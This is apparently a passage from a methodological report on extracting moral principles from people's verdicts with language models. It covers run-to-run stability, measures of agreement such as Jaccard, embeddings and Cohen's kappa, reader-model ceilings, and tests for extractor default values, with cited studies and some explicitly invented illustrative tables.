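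In their example from AlpacaEval, only three of the first ten principles on the two lists are the same. The ranking rule tends to choose near-duplicates, because if one principle scores well, a slight rewording of it will too. The principles it chooses favour replies that are "more descriptive and elaborate", give "detailed justification" or offer "more detailed actionable steps". The greedy list also covers bullet points, hashtags, character development and code examples. Someone reading the first list would probably conclude that the annotators cared mostly about detail, while someone reading the second would conclude that they cared about many unrelated things. The accuracies don't support one conclusion over the other, and the two procedures differ only in a line of code that most readers wouldn't think to ask about.

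### Repeating an extraction when the rule is known

Real verdicts have no known correct rule to check an extraction against, so researchers sometimes generate verdicts from a rule they chose and try to recover it. Findeis and colleagues created 30 verdicts from three principles: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The extracted lists often matched these closely. But this was an easy test, because each principle concerned a separate subject and had no exceptions.

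Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, repeated the extraction on an easy rule and a harder one. They studied small language models that other researchers had trained to recommend for or against buying a car according to a hidden rule. They gave the extractor, GPT-5.1, ten of a model's recommendations and scores estimating how much each detail of the car had influenced them. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule in English, and a second language model used that rule to predict the recommendations for 90 other cars.

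The easy rule was to buy any car from 2010 or earlier. All five runs recovered it, with slightly different wording, and predicted every recommendation correctly. The harder rule was a short series of questions about fuel economy, interior and horsepower. None of the five runs recovered it:

| Run | When to buy, according to the extracted rule | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Cloth interior and at most $80,000, or leather and $25,000 to $55,000 | 76% |
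| 2 | Cloth and under $80,000, or leather, under $60,000 and under 30 miles per gallon | 87% |
| 3 | An odd number of these hold: cloth interior, used condition, front-wheel drive | 47% |
| 4 | 18 to 27 or 40 to 45 miles per gallon | 57% |
| 5 | Cloth and under $80,000, or leather and $25,000 to $60,000 | 77% |

Agreement between runs shows that the extraction is stable, but a stable extraction can still be wrong. Runs 1, 2 and 5 are fairly similar, yet all three rely on price, which is not in the planted rule, and no run includes horsepower, which is. Keeping the features that most runs share would wrongly include price and leave out both horsepower and fuel economy.

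Wang and colleagues attribute the variation to the extractor, which doesn't always write the same rule when it repeats the task. In their main experiments, they run each trial five times, drop the best and worst accuracies and average the other three, which gives 70% for the harder rule. This makes the accuracy estimate steadier, but you can't average five rules about different features in the same way.

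These two rules are only examples, so they don't give a rate either, and ten recommendations are very few for a rule with several conditions. But the examples do show that a method can be perfectly repeatable on a simple rule and unreliable on a complicated one. So if an extractor did well on a planted principle such as "never lie", we would still know little about how well it handles a principle with several exceptions.

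### Fixing the seed

Fixing the random seed and setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely word every time, might remove the variation. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) did both in *From Judgments to Issues*, on a different task. They used DeepSeek V3 to list the legal issues that Italian tax judges had decided in each of 50 judgments, then repeated the procedure with identical settings.

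The first run found 78 issues and the second found 83, with 63 in common. Agreement was measured by F1, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number on both lists. This gives 126/161, or 78.3%. For 30 of the 50 judgments, the two runs found exactly the same issues. Two experts in tax law, working separately on 20 of the judgments, had an F1 of 88.1%. The gap between the runs and the experts was wider for the legal sources attached to each issue, where F1 was 73.2% for the runs and 97.1% for the experts. A person had to decide which differently worded issues were the same, so some of the measured disagreement may come from the matching.

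Repeated extraction of moral principles might vary more than this, because a judgment usually discusses the issues it decides, while a verdict about a case may come with no reasons. This is only a guess, since none of these five papers repeats an extraction on verdicts about moral cases. Anyone who wants to know how stable their extracted principles are will have to measure it.

### A design that separates the causes

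A fully crossed design runs the extraction with every combination of verdict sample, extractor and seed. Rerunning it once with a new sample and a new extractor would show that the result varies, but not which change was responsible. With five samples, three extractors and five seeds, there are 75 runs. Everything else stays the same, including the prompts, the number of clusters, the selection rule and the reader model that tests and applies the principles.

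Some verdicts must first be set aside for testing. One can then create each sample by drawing *n* verdicts with replacement from the *n* that remain, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. This imitates what might have happened if the person had judged a different set of similar cases. The seeds serve as repeats within each combination of sample and extractor, since seed 3 for one language model is unrelated to seed 3 for another.

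The reader model then applies all 75 principle sets to the held-out cases. For any two sets, let *D* be the share of cases on which their verdicts differ. (A measure that compares the principles themselves would also be worth computing.) The 75 sets form 2,775 pairs, which fall into four groups. The disagreement figures here are invented for illustration:

| Verdict sample | Extractor | Number of pairs | Average *D* |
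| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same | Same | 150 | *D*₀ = 10% |
| Different | Same | 750 | *D*_S = 20% |
| Same | Different | 375 | *D*_E = 30% |
| Different | Different | 1,500 | *D*_SE = 36% |

If we write "permitted" as 1 and "forbidden" as 0, *D* is the average squared difference between two sets of verdicts. It therefore divides into parts in the same way as a variance:

- repeated runs: *D*₀ = 10 points
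- verdict sample: *D*_SE − *D*_E = 6 points
- extractor: *D*_SE − *D*_S = 16 points
- sample and extractor in combination: *D*_S + *D*_E − *D*_SE − *D*₀ = 4 points

These parts add up to the 36 points of disagreement between runs that share neither a sample nor an extractor. The last part is positive when changing the sample affects extractors differently. The first part includes the reader model's inconsistency, which one can estimate by having it apply the same principle set twice.

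In this example, the choice of extractor matters more than the choice of verdicts. Repeating the design with twice as many verdicts would help explain why. If the extractor's contribution shrinks, the original design probably had too few verdicts. If it stays at 16 points, the extractors may be adding their own preferences. Reversing the verdicts would test this more directly.

A small figure for the extractor would be harder to interpret. Three language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, just as three of the five runs on the car rule gave price. The same design is worth running on verdicts generated from a known principle of similar complexity, to check whether stable results are also correct. With only five samples and three extractors, the variance estimates will be rough in any case.

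The cost is modest. In each run of the original algorithm, Clifford and colleagues made about 100 calls to a language model to propose principles, 10,000 to test them and 1,000 to produce the final verdicts. At their average prices, each run would cost about $7, and all 75 would cost roughly $550, though stronger models would cost more. Adding a second selection rule requires no further proposals or tests, because both rules use the votes already collected.

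## Measuring how far two principle sets agree

Repeated extractions rarely return the same sentences, so checking whether they returned the same principles requires a way to compare them. The crossed design used *D*, the share of cases on which two principle sets give different verdicts. Comparing the texts takes less work because it needs no new cases, but two sets can have similar wording and still give different verdicts, or give the same verdict on every case despite being worded differently.

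### Comparing the texts

The simplest comparison counts what two lists, X and Y, have in common. The Jaccard index is

*J* = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|,

the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. The items can be whole principles or single words. Clifford and colleagues' two selection rules produced lists that shared three of their first ten principles, which gives 3/17, or 18%. F1, the measure Piccioli and colleagues used for the two runs on Italian tax judgments, is never lower than the Jaccard index. Their F1 of 78.3% corresponds to a Jaccard index of 63/98, or 64%, so a reader needs to know which of the two a paper reports.

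Exact matching counts paraphrases of the same principle as different. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, had eleven language models list the rules and other parts of 19 real instruction files, up to three times each. Repeated runs had an average Jaccard index of only 0.22. Some mismatches were trivial, such as "SECTION_WHEN_TO_USE" in one run and "RULE:WHEN_TO_USE" in another for the same part. But removing such prefixes and standardising punctuation raised the average only to 0.25. Synonyms still counted as different, so Sarkar doesn't claim that all the remaining disagreement is real.

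Word overlap can easily overstate or understate how far two principles agree. "Put lives before promises" and "put promises before lives" contain the same four words, yet they conflict whenever someone must break a promise to save a life. Principle B, "lie or break a promise only if a life is at stake", has no words in common with "deceiving others and going back on your word are fine just when somebody could otherwise die", though the two give practically the same verdicts.

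Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, handle paraphrase better. The similarity between two embeddings *u* and *v* is usually the cosine of the angle between them, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. To compare two lists of principles, one computes this similarity for every pair with one principle from each list and finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total. The score is that total divided by the length of the longer list, so each unmatched principle counts as zero. Without the one-to-one rule, five rewordings of "be honest" could all match a single principle on the other list.

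The best matching depends on all the pairs together. Suppose X₁ has a similarity of 0.9 to Y₁ and 0.8 to Y₂, while X₂ has 0.8 to Y₁ and 0.2 to Y₂. Taking the closest pair first leaves X₂ with Y₂, for an average of 0.55. Matching X₁ with Y₂ and X₂ with Y₁ averages 0.8. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best matching quickly even for long lists. Scores for lists extracted from unrelated verdicts provide a useful baseline, since an embedding model may assign fairly high similarity to any two moral principles.

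This measure ignores order. Suppose X is "save lives, keep promises" and Y is "keep promises, save lives", and the earlier principle on each list takes priority when the two conflict. Every principle has a perfect match, so the score is 1, but X permits the man to break his promise to pull the child out of the river, and Y forbids it. Adding "not" or "unless" can also barely change an embedding, because most of the sentence stays the same. A and A\*, the variant with the perfectly informed observer, may score low because only one mentions an observer, even though they always give the same verdicts.

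Entailment is a more demanding test. A person or a language model reads all of X and decides, for each principle in Y, whether anyone who accepts X must also accept it. The score is the share of Y's principles that follow from X. Repeating the test from Y to X matters because entailment can hold in only one direction. Anyone who accepts "lie only if a life is at stake and nobody objects" must also accept "lie only if a life is at stake", but the reverse isn't true. Entailment also works when one principle on either list corresponds to two on the other, which one-to-one matching can't handle.

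The results depend on what the judges count as a match. An expert matched 63 pairs of legal issues from two runs for Piccioli and colleagues, but in 7 of those pairs the runs had no legal source in common. The model may have invented some of the sources. Similarly, a judge who matches principles by topic could pair two that rest on quite different considerations.

Even perfect judgments of entailment wouldn't show how often a difference between two principle sets matters. If we add "or if the person wronged is a burglar" to B, the new principle isn't equivalent to B, but the two agree on nearly every lie and broken promise that people encounter. To find out how much two principle sets differ in practice, we have to apply them to cases.

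### Verdicts on the original cases

Let *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ be the verdicts of X and Y on case *i*. The agreement between X and Y on *n* cases is the share of cases where *x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ, which equals 1 − *D*.

The cases used for the extraction are the obvious place to start because they are already at hand, but rival principle sets are most likely to agree on them, as A, B and C do.

The exact limits are easy to derive. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, X reproduces a share *a* of the given ones, and Y reproduces a share *b*. Let *s* be the share of cases that both get right. Then both get 1 − *a* − *b* + *s* wrong. When both are wrong they agree, because only one wrong verdict is available, so

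agreement = 1 − *a* − *b* + 2*s*.

The overlap *s* is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, so the highest possible agreement is 1 − |*a* − *b*|. The overlap is at least the larger of *a* + *b* − 1 and zero, so the lowest possible agreement is |*a* + *b* − 1|. If the two sets make their errors independently, the expected agreement is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) use the same reasoning in *Beyond accuracy* to compare the mistakes of people and image classifiers.

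| Fit of X | Fit of Y | Lowest agreement | If errors are independent | Highest agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65.7% | 66.0% | 31.7% | 55.0% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 90.5% | 100% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

The first row has the accuracies of the two PRISM lists from the last section. The wide range shows that similar accuracy is very weak evidence that two principle sets make similar predictions.

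When two sets each match 95% of the case judgments, they must agree with each other on at least 90% of the cases, so reporting 92% agreement would add almost nothing to what their fit already implied. If "required" is a third possible verdict, both sets can get a case wrong and still disagree about it. The highest possible agreement stays the same, but the lowest becomes *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative, where *a* and *b* are the shares of judgments the two sets match.

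### Verdicts on new cases

These limits apply only to the cases used to measure fit. Two sets that fit every original verdict can agree on every case in a new batch or on none. For example, A, B and C each fit all four verdicts, but any two of them disagree on half of the 32 kinds of case.

Agreement on new cases is the most informative of these measures. Like ambiguity and discrepancy, it can be measured without knowing the correct verdicts, but it depends on the choice of cases. If most of them are easy, such as whether one may poison a neighbour for fun, almost any two sets will agree. How to choose cases that separate the rivals is a separate problem.

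The reader model can also inflate agreement. If its verdicts reflect its own moral views instead of the principles, two unrelated lists will appear to agree. Researchers can check for this by having the model judge the same cases without any principles and measuring how often those verdicts match the ones it gives with X and with Y.

Two principle sets can agree on every verdict for different reasons, as A and A\* do. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list by different methods but always return the same output.

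Agreement also does not make either set correct. Sarkar compared models' consistency in labelling the parts of a prompt with the share of correct labels they found. The larger of two models from the company Mistral was slightly more consistent (a Jaccard index of 0.80 against 0.77), but it found 84% of the correct labels, while the smaller model found 94%.

### Correcting for chance

Two sets that both forbid most acts will agree often even if they have nothing else in common. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction. His reasoning, as *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) recounts it, was that some agreement is to be expected by chance and that a good measure should count only the excess. Cohen's kappa is

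*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement one would expect if the two sets gave their verdicts independently. If X permits a share *p* of the cases and Y permits a share *q*, then *p*ₑ = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it can be negative.

Here are two invented batches of 100 new cases:

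| | Mostly forbidden acts | Evenly divided acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sets permit | 5 | 45 |
| Only X permits | 5 | 5 |
| Only Y permits | 5 | 5 |
| Both sets forbid | 85 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first batch, each set permits 10% of the acts, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. The two sets' actual agreement is 8 points above chance, out of a possible 18. In the second batch, it is 40 points above chance, out of a possible 50.

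Suppose Y copies X's verdict in a share *c* of cases and otherwise draws a verdict at random, permitting as often as X does. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that kappa then equals *c*. A kappa of 0.44 is therefore what we would see if Y copied X in 44% of cases and drew its other verdicts at random in this way. This reading is more useful than the usual verbal scale, which *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) describes as somewhat arbitrary. On that scale 0.44 is "moderate" agreement, but the same overview cites another view on which anything below 0.60 indicates significant disagreement.

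Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If X forbids everything and Y forbids 95 acts out of 100, they agree on 95% of the cases, but kappa is zero. Piccioli and colleagues found a similar result when two tax-law experts rated the form of 28 summaries from 1 to 5. The experts gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, but kappa was −0.11 because almost every score was a 4 or a 5. They therefore relied mainly on a different coefficient, Gwet's AC2, which was 0.98. Researchers comparing moral principles can usually avoid the problem by choosing cases so that each set of principles permits roughly half of them. Publishing the four counts, as in the table, lets readers calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

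A difference in strictness also limits kappa. If the shares of cases that the two sets permit differ by *d*, kappa can be at most (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²), a bound that *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives for the accuracies of two decision-makers. When X permits 60% of the acts and Y permits 40%, the maximum is 0.62, even if X permits everything that Y permits. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (2020) objects to kappa partly because it doesn't fully control for agreement that such totals force. This seems a minor fault for moral principles, since being stricter is a real way of disagreeing. But a low kappa could mean either that one set is stricter or that the two sets permit quite different acts, and the four counts show which is the case.

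Two principle sets agree on the original cases partly because both fit them. Geirhos and colleagues remove this effect by computing kappa on whether each answer is right or wrong, so that chance agreement depends on the sets' accuracy. For the two PRISM lists, chance agreement would be 55.0%. If the lists agreed on 80% of the test cases, this version of kappa would be (80 − 55) / (100 − 55), or 0.56. New cases usually come without a right answer, so one has to compute kappa from the verdicts themselves.

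Estimating kappa precisely takes many cases. Klein and colleagues recommend measuring the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which means resampling the cases with replacement many times, recomputing kappa each time and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, this range was about 0.2 wide at 400 cases. When they applied the method to published comparisons between image classifiers and people, many of the reported differences between classifiers were no longer statistically significant.

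### The ceiling set by the reader model

Because reader models are inconsistent, two different principle sets can't be expected to agree more often than one set agrees with itself.

Clifford and colleagues' figure of about 81%, given in the last section, is close to such a ceiling. They also compared different models. They took ten principles from each of six extractors and had all six models apply all 60 principles to pairs of texts at temperature zero.

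| Who applied the principle | Agreed on whether it applied | Agreed on which text it favoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same model twice | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Two different models | 82.8% | 72.2% |

The last column covers only pairs where both readings found the principle applicable. (The paper's list of contributions gives 73.0% instead of 72.2%, but in its results section 73.0% is the figure for the rewritten principles from ICAI+.) Agreement between different models varies widely around the average, from 79.9% for DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o to 65.4% for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-nano.

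So if one person applies X with one model and another applies Y with a different model, their verdicts could differ a good deal even if X and Y were identical. How the principles are combined matters too. Clifford and colleagues also had a language model give verdicts after reading a whole list of principles, and these matched a majority vote of the same principles only 73.4% of the time. A fair comparison of two principle sets has to use the same reader model, prompt and rule for combining principles.

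One can then estimate how much of the disagreement is noise. Call the verdict that the reader model gives most often on a case the settled verdict, and suppose each reading departs from it at random, equally often on every case. Let *r* be the probability that two readings of the same set agree, and *t* the share of cases on which the settled verdicts of X and Y differ. Where the settled verdicts match, one reading of X and one of Y agree with probability *r*. Where they differ, the readings agree only if exactly one of them slips, which has probability 1 − *r*. The observed agreement *o* is therefore (1 − *t*)*r* + *t*(1 − *r*), and solving for *t* gives

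*t* = (*r* − *o*) / (2*r* − 1).

For the figures in the table, this is (0.805 − 0.722) / 0.61, or about 14%. On these assumptions, the rate at which two models interpret a principle differently is about half the raw disagreement rate of 27.8%. The estimate is rough, since the margin of error on the 80.5% alone is 3.2 points.

Slips are probably more common on hard cases, so the assumption that they are equally common everywhere is doubtful. Suppose instead that the model's verdicts vary only on certain cases, the same ones for both sets, and are random on those. Then the settled verdicts differ on *r* − *o* of all cases, which is a smaller figure than the equal-slips assumption gives. It is reasonable to report both figures.

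These percentages are also for single principles. A verdict based on thirty principles might be more consistent, because errors on individual principles can cancel out, or less consistent, because the model must also weigh the principles against each other. Anyone comparing two principle sets should therefore measure the ceiling for whole sets, by having the reader model apply each set to the new cases twice.

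If the ceiling is low, one can have the model read each case three times and take the majority verdict. If the model's errors are independent across readings, this would raise a ceiling of 80.5% to about 94%. It wouldn't correct a consistent misreading, which the model would repeat each time.

### A minimum report

A comparison of two principle sets should report at least kappa, the reader model's ceiling, the sets' agreement on new cases, and the number and source of those cases. The text measures are worth adding to help explain why two sets disagree, but they can't replace the verdicts.

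Suppose X and Y agree on 75% of 400 new cases, and each permits half of them. The 95% interval for agreement is roughly 71% to 79%, and kappa is 0.50. If the reader model agrees with itself 85% of the time on each set, the settled verdicts differ on between 10% and 14% of the cases, depending on how its inconsistencies are distributed. If it agrees with itself only 75% of the time, the comparison provides no evidence that X and Y differ.

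## Checking whether the principles come from the language model

A language model's *default values* are the moral preferences it expresses when given no principles or verdicts to follow. When a model extracts principles from a person's verdicts, these preferences can determine which of several equally fitting sets it returns. Two extracted sets may therefore agree either because both capture the person's verdicts or because the same model produced both and its default values favored the same principles each time.

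### How default values get into the principles

They can enter as soon as the extractor proposes principles. A, B and C all explain why the woman may lie to get a man with a failing heart to hospital. An extractor that tends to explain acts by their effects will probably propose A, and no later step can select B or C if the extractor didn't propose them.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, measured a similar tendency in a study of peer review. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini what makes one scientific paper appear stronger than another, without showing it any papers. Over 250 runs it gave 5,000 answers, many of them about ideals such as theoretical rigour. They then showed it pairs of papers with different review scores and asked it to explain the difference. They repeated this for four rounds, each time using pairs that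 the earlier explanations didn't cover. The first-round explanations were the most common among the answers given without data. Later explanations, about storytelling and a paper's links to other research, were rarer among those answers but accounted for more of the scores. An extraction that stops after one round may therefore return much of what the model would have written without seeing the data.

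Models also bring up some values more or less often than people do. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) classified the values in the alternatives that people and six models proposed for moral dilemmas. In one group of dilemmas, freedom's share was 6.0% for people, 2.7% for GPT-5 and 1.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, while cooperation's was 7.3%, 6.0% and 21.3%. Inventing an alternative is a different task from explaining a verdict, but an extractor with the same tendencies might seldom propose a principle about freedom, even when the verdicts depend on it.

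Findeis and colleagues tell the extractor to limit each principle to ten words, which would exclude A, B and C as worded here. A short substitute such as "avoid unnecessary deception" leaves the reader model to decide which deception is necessary. The reader model also decides when a principle is relevant, so its defaults can push a principle below the algorithm's 10% threshold.

Finally, the reader model has to decide cases that the principles leave open. Findeis and colleagues instruct it to choose at random when no principle applies, and one version of the prompt adds that it must not follow its own opinion. It may follow its opinion anyway. Clifford and colleagues found that, with the original algorithm's principles, a language model reading the whole list was nearly four points more accurate than a majority vote of the principles. With the clearer principles from ICAI+, the gap was about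 one point, well within the margins of error. They conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the reader model rather than the list.

Some of what a language model adds is background knowledge rather than a default value. Applying B requires knowing that heart failure can kill, and applying C requires estimating how a neighbour would react to the lie. One way to tell this knowledge from a moral preference is to check whether people who disagree about the act would still agree on the point. Defenders of A and B can agree that the man might have died, but they may disagree about whether being deceived is itself a harm. A reader model that counts it as one has therefore added a moral view.

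In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral concepts inside 14 models. Half of these models had not had the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For each of five concerns, such as care and authority, they averaged a model's internal activity over scenarios about that concern and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The difference gave a direction in the model's activity, which helped separate Reddit posts that people had labelled with the concern from other posts. This structure was present before the assistant training, which changed parts of it. So a model can represent that a case involves authority before anyone trains it to respond in a particular way. But adding one of these directions to the model's activity shifted its moral judgments, so a model's knowledge of what a case involves is not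 completely separate from its preferences.

### Matching, opposed and reversed verdicts

Findeis and colleagues tested in 2024 whether extraction could overcome a model's preferences. They wrote three sets of 30 verdicts. One was the set about pets, colours and ice cream described earlier, on which they expected the model to be neutral. Another favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those verdicts. GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted principles from each set and then tried to reproduce the same 30 verdicts, with these average results over six runs:

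| Verdicts | Fit with no principles | Fit with extracted principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated to the model's preferences | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Matching its preferences | 100% | 92.2% |
| Opposed to its preferences | 0% | 84.4% |

The rise from 0% to 84.4% shows that the extracted principles carried a lot of information about the verdicts. The test included no new cases, though.

In a harder test, Findeis and colleagues reversed every preference in the AlpacaEval dataset and had GPT-4o extract principles from 65 of them. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo then applied the same lists of principles to 65 other pairs.

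| Reader model | Verdicts | Fit with no principles | Fit with extracted principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | original | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | original | 64.9% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | reversed | 35.9% | 39.5% |

GPT-4o mostly followed the reversed principles. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have kept choosing the replies it would have chosen without them. Both models received the same lists, so the difference comes from how they applied them.

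We can estimate how much each reader model relied on its defaults. Suppose it decides a share *λ* of cases by its default values and the rest by the list, and that the list is equally accurate on original and reversed verdicts. Reversal then changes the fit only through the cases decided by default, so

*λ* = (fit on original − fit on reversed) / (baseline on original − baseline on reversed),

where the baseline is the fit with no principles. This gives less than 5% for GPT-4o and about 96% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. With only six runs, either figure could be off by 15 points or so.

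Principles are hardest to test on verdicts that match a model's defaults, as many of the original AlpacaEval verdicts do. GPT-4o reproduced 72.6% of them with no principles, so we learn very little about a list of principles from its score of 68.5%. A vague or irrelevant list could score as well if the reader model ignored it. This is a problem because developers train assistants on human preferences, so ordinary people's verdicts will often match the defaults.

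Doing well on reversed verdicts doesn't prove that the principles are right, either. If we flipped every answer GPT-4o gives without principles, the flipped answers would score 72.3% on the reversed verdicts, which is better than the extracted principles did. A list of principles could therefore succeed just by getting the model to pick the worse reply. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few opposing principles can bring out an "opposite persona" that reverses the model's choices even where no principle applies. Reversing only some of the verdicts would be a better test. If we reverse the verdicts on promises but not those on lies, a model that inverts everything will get the cases about lies wrong.

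The extractor also had a hint, since one of the two standard prompts states that the annotator was looking for bad samples. When Findeis and colleagues used a single neutral prompt and asked for one principle per pair, GPT-3.5-Turbo's fit to the opposed synthetic verdicts fell from 84.4% to 62.8%, with very large differences between runs. GPT-4o's fit to the reversed AlpacaEval verdicts hardly changed, but it fell to 40.8% when they skipped the steps that test and filter the principles. Those steps were therefore responsible for much of the method's success in overcoming the model's preferences.

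With 324 verdicts for extracting principles and 324 for testing, GPT-4o's score on the reversed data was 33.8% without principles and 61.5% with them, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's rose from 45.8% to 54.2%. One of GPT-4o's lists of principles also raised the scores of other models, from 24.2% to 58.9% for Claude 3 Opus and from 36.9% to 59.7% for Claude 3 Haiku, though GPT-4o scored higher with the same list, at 70.0%.

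All of these models are now old. Clifford and colleagues ran extractions with newer ones, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but didn't reverse any verdicts. The closest recent evidence comes from a simpler task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model it tested could learn swapped labels from examples, such as calling hateful text "non-hate". Those models only had to label new texts, whereas an extractor has to state the rule. It is reasonable to expect current extractors to do better than GPT-4o did, but this would need to be tested.

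### Measurements of default values

Several recent studies measure the moral preferences that an extractor might already have. Many use moral foundations theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and sometimes liberty.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models put more weight on care and fairness than the Americans did, and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. Models from different companies also differed systematically. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten models make 29,134 choices between acts and rated the acts with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. Authority had the highest average in eight models and loyalty in the other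 two, while sanctity came last in all ten. Care averaged 994, below authority at 1019 and above sanctity at 972. On the usual Elo scale, an act with authority's average score would be chosen over one with sanctity's only about 57% of the time.

These results on care and authority seem to conflict because one study compares models with people and the other compares acts with each other. The scores also depend on which acts represent each concern. A published profile of a model is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its defaults on the cases used in the extraction.

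*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models judge acts by their outcomes (*consequentialist* reasoning) or by duties and rules (*deontological* reasoning). The study gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. Another model sorted their reasons into 16 types, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. Deontological reasons were more common when the models reasoned before deciding, and consequentialist reasons were more common when they decided first and explained afterwards.

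That could matter for extraction, because an extractor always explains a verdict someone has already given. If the same pattern holds when a model explains another person's verdict, extractors will tend to propose consequentialist principles such as A. Samway and colleagues didn't test this, and their classification is disputable. For example, they count saving the vulnerable as deontological, but a consequentialist might save the vulnerable because they stand to lose most.

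In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) asked five models to judge 100 scenarios and name the ethical framework they had used. In at least three quarters of the answers, the models named utilitarianism (the best-known form of consequentialism) or deontology. Gemini 3 Flash chose utilitarianism about 59% of the time, while GPT-5.5 chose deontology in 41% to 45% of its answers, the highest share among the five.

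Turning on the models' reasoning mode changed the named framework more often than the verdict. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it changed the framework in 9% of scenarios and the verdict in 1%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 19% and 8%. So the stated principle may change even when the verdict stays the same.

All five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement like kappa that allows more than two judges, was 0.78 over all 100. It was 0.08 on the other 21, but that figure is bound to be low because Madur picked out those scenarios because the models disagreed on them. Madur also wrote all 100 scenarios alone and took only three answers per setting, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. The 79 shared verdicts are still a reason to expect that swapping extractors will miss some default values.

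Question wording can also distort these measurements. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on the trolley dilemma, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves several. GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers to "Should I...?", mostly because it declined to give advice, which could be mistaken for deontology. When asked "Is it morally permissible...?", all four models converged on the utilitarian answer. A baseline should therefore use several wordings and count refusals separately.

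### A test procedure

These studies suggest five checks. The first is a baseline in which the reader model judges the held-out cases without any principles. The closer its verdicts are to the person's, the less evidence a high fit provides about the extracted principles.

Another check is to shuffle the verdicts, reassigning them to the same cases at random, and run the whole extraction again, perhaps 20 times. Unlike reversal, which leaves a pattern for the extractor to find, shuffling removes any systematic connection between the verdicts and the cases, so a principle that keeps recurring must come from somewhere else. Usually it will come from the extractor's defaults. It could also come from the subject of the cases, since stories about lying may prompt "be honest" whatever the verdicts are. Extracting from a different collection of cases helps to separate these explanations. Bao and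 colleagues' request for hypotheses without data is a similar control, but it doesn't show how the extractor responds to cases whose verdicts are meaningless.

The person might still hold a recurring principle, because she may share the model's values. But its appearance on the list is no evidence that she holds it.

Researchers can measure how much evidence a principle's appearance provides by planting it. They generate verdicts from the principle, count how often the extractor recovers it, and compare that with the count for shuffled verdicts. If "keep promises" turns up in 18 of 20 extractions when planted and in 12 of 20 with shuffled verdicts, it is 1.5 times as likely to appear when the verdicts follow it. If it turns up in 2 of the 20 shuffled runs, the ratio is 9. The planted principles should include some that conflict with the model's usual answers and some as complicated as those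 the researchers hope to find. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) varies the number of rules, the wording of the examples, the sample size and the share of wrong labels. One method using GPT-4o scored 96.7% on one of the paper's two datasets and 50.0% on the other, so testing a single planted principle isn't enough.

The next check is to reverse all the verdicts, and then only those on one subject. The final check is to swap the extractor, as in the crossed design. A principle that only one extractor finds may reflect that model's defaults, but it may also be a good idea that the others missed.

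Here are invented results for three language models, each of which extracted principles from the same person's verdicts and then applied its own list to held-out cases:

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit with no principles | 78% | 78% | 55% |
| Fit with extracted principles | 80% | 80% | 82% |
| Fit after reversing all verdicts and extracting again | 76% | 30% | 79% |
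| Planted principles recovered | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shuffled runs that returned the top principle | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

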